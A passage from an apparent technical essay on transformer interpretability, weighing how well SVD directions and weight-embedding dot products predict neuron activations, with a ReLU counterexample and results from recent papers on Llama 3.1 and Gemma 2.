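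I would not treat this experiment as a test of whether the dot product predicts the neuron's response, because it measured the token's probability rather than the neuron's activation. A head can also change that probability directly or through other neurons. Recording the neuron's activation before and after removing each head would have tested the score.

### Singular vectors of the input weights

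Some researchers look for the directions to which a whole layer is most sensitive, rather than studying its neurons one by one. They use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a layer's matrix of input weights as

$$W=\sum_i\lambda_i\,p_iq_i^{\top}$$

The vectors $q_i$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, and the vectors $p_i$ are perpendicular patterns across the layer's neurons. The singular value $\lambda_i$ is how strongly direction $q_i$ produces pattern $p_i$, so $\lambda_i(q_i\cdot\hat{x})$ is the exact amount of $p_i$ in the neurons' scores.

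In 2022, interpretability researchers applied this to GPT-2 and listed the tokens whose embeddings were most similar to each singular vector. Many lists had a clear theme, such as politics or online business. GPT-3 identified themes for about 70% to 80% of the first 30 singular vectors in the feed-forward layers of three GPT-2 models, though the researchers warned that it tended to report too many. They found no themes when they applied the method to random matrices.

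A theme in a list of tokens shows which direction the weights point in, but not how the layer responds. The researchers also deleted a direction related to fire and found that the model became less likely to predict "fire". But that direction came from an attention head, which has no activation function between the matrix that reads the stream and the one that writes to it, so the experiment can't show that the method works for feed-forward layers.

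A commenter asked how much of the models' performance the linear assumption explained. He suggested finding all the output directions related to "fire", removing their direct effect on the prediction, and checking whether accuracy collapsed on sentences that continue with "fire". The researchers thought this was a good idea and planned to pursue it. The test would have covered only what neurons write to the stream, not what activates them.

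Another commenter noted that singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are nearly equal. If two values are exactly equal, we can rotate the two directions together and get an equally valid decomposition, so we can't tell from the SVD which pair the model uses. SVD also gives at most as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions, while superposition allows a model to represent many more features.

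Later work has kept the basic idea. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses singular directions to look for separate computations within attention heads and feed-forward layers. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, calls each pair of singular vectors a "detector-effector unit". The detector detects a pattern in the input, and its score controls how strongly the unit writes the effector. In GPT-2 models, this paper's method identified important pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary network.

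The detector-effector description is exact for a single matrix. But in a feed-forward layer, the effectors of the input matrix are patterns of pre-activations, which the activation function then mixes. Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons without biases, both singular values are 1, and the patterns are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. If only the first detector has a score of 1, the activations are $(0.71,0.71)$. If only the second does, they are $(0.71,0)$. If both do, the activations are $(1.41,0)$ rather than the sum of the two, $(1.41,0.71)$, because the patterns cancel at the second neuron. A detector's score alone therefore doesn't determine its effect on the stream.

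*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) avoids this mistake by using dot products only within a matrix. The paper splits each weight matrix into simple pieces and measures a piece's activity by the dot product of the matrix's input with one vector. To estimate how pieces of different matrices affect each other, it uses gradients, which account for the slope of the activation function.

### Comparisons with measured activations

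In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) ran the closest test of whether directions derived from a neuron's weights predict its activations. They studied the gate weights of 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and two of Gemma 2 2B. For each neuron, they searched for directions similar to its gate weights but aligned with an unusually small set of tokens. A language model described each direction using those tokens and the texts that activated it most. Another prompt produced 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A direction passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others.

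| Model and layer | Directions that passed | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 71% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 58% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 46% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 47% | 24% |

The weights clearly contain information about what activates these neurons. But a simpler method, which took the tokens that aligned best with the gate weights, did no better than chance in Gemma. The simpler method is much closer to the usual practice of scoring a neuron against token embeddings, so its failure is a reason not to trust the resulting token lists without checking them by running the model.

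The pass rates don't show whether a direction with twice the score activates the neuron twice as much, because a direction passes if the average difference is statistically significant, even if it is small. The random baseline is also well above the 5% expected from the significance test alone, perhaps because the matching texts differed from the others in more than their topic. And the descriptions drew on real texts as well as the weights, so the pass rates don't depend on the weights alone.

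Avrahamy and colleagues also removed directions from the gate weights. They assigned each of a neuron's 1,000 most activating examples to the direction with which it had the highest dot product. Removing that direction brought the activation close to zero, while removing another direction hardly changed it. Some drop was likely because they had chosen the examples for their large dot products with the removed direction. But a drop to nearly zero suggests that a single direction can supply most of a gate's score on strongly activating inputs.

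Transcoder features, like neurons, have input weights and a threshold. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports tokens whose embeddings matched a feature's input weights but did not activate it when run through the model. In another case, the input weights correctly predicted the response. For the prompt "The team completed all", the token embedding contributed 60.67 to one feature, and the next largest contribution was 8.39.

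We should expect failures like the first from rarely active neurons too. In the earlier example, the contribution accounts for a quarter of the pre-activation's variance. If that neuron is active on 3% of tokens, it is active only about 15% of the time even when the contribution is two standard deviations above its average. That is five times its usual rate, so the dot product is informative, but the neuron is still off on most of the tokens the dot product picks out.
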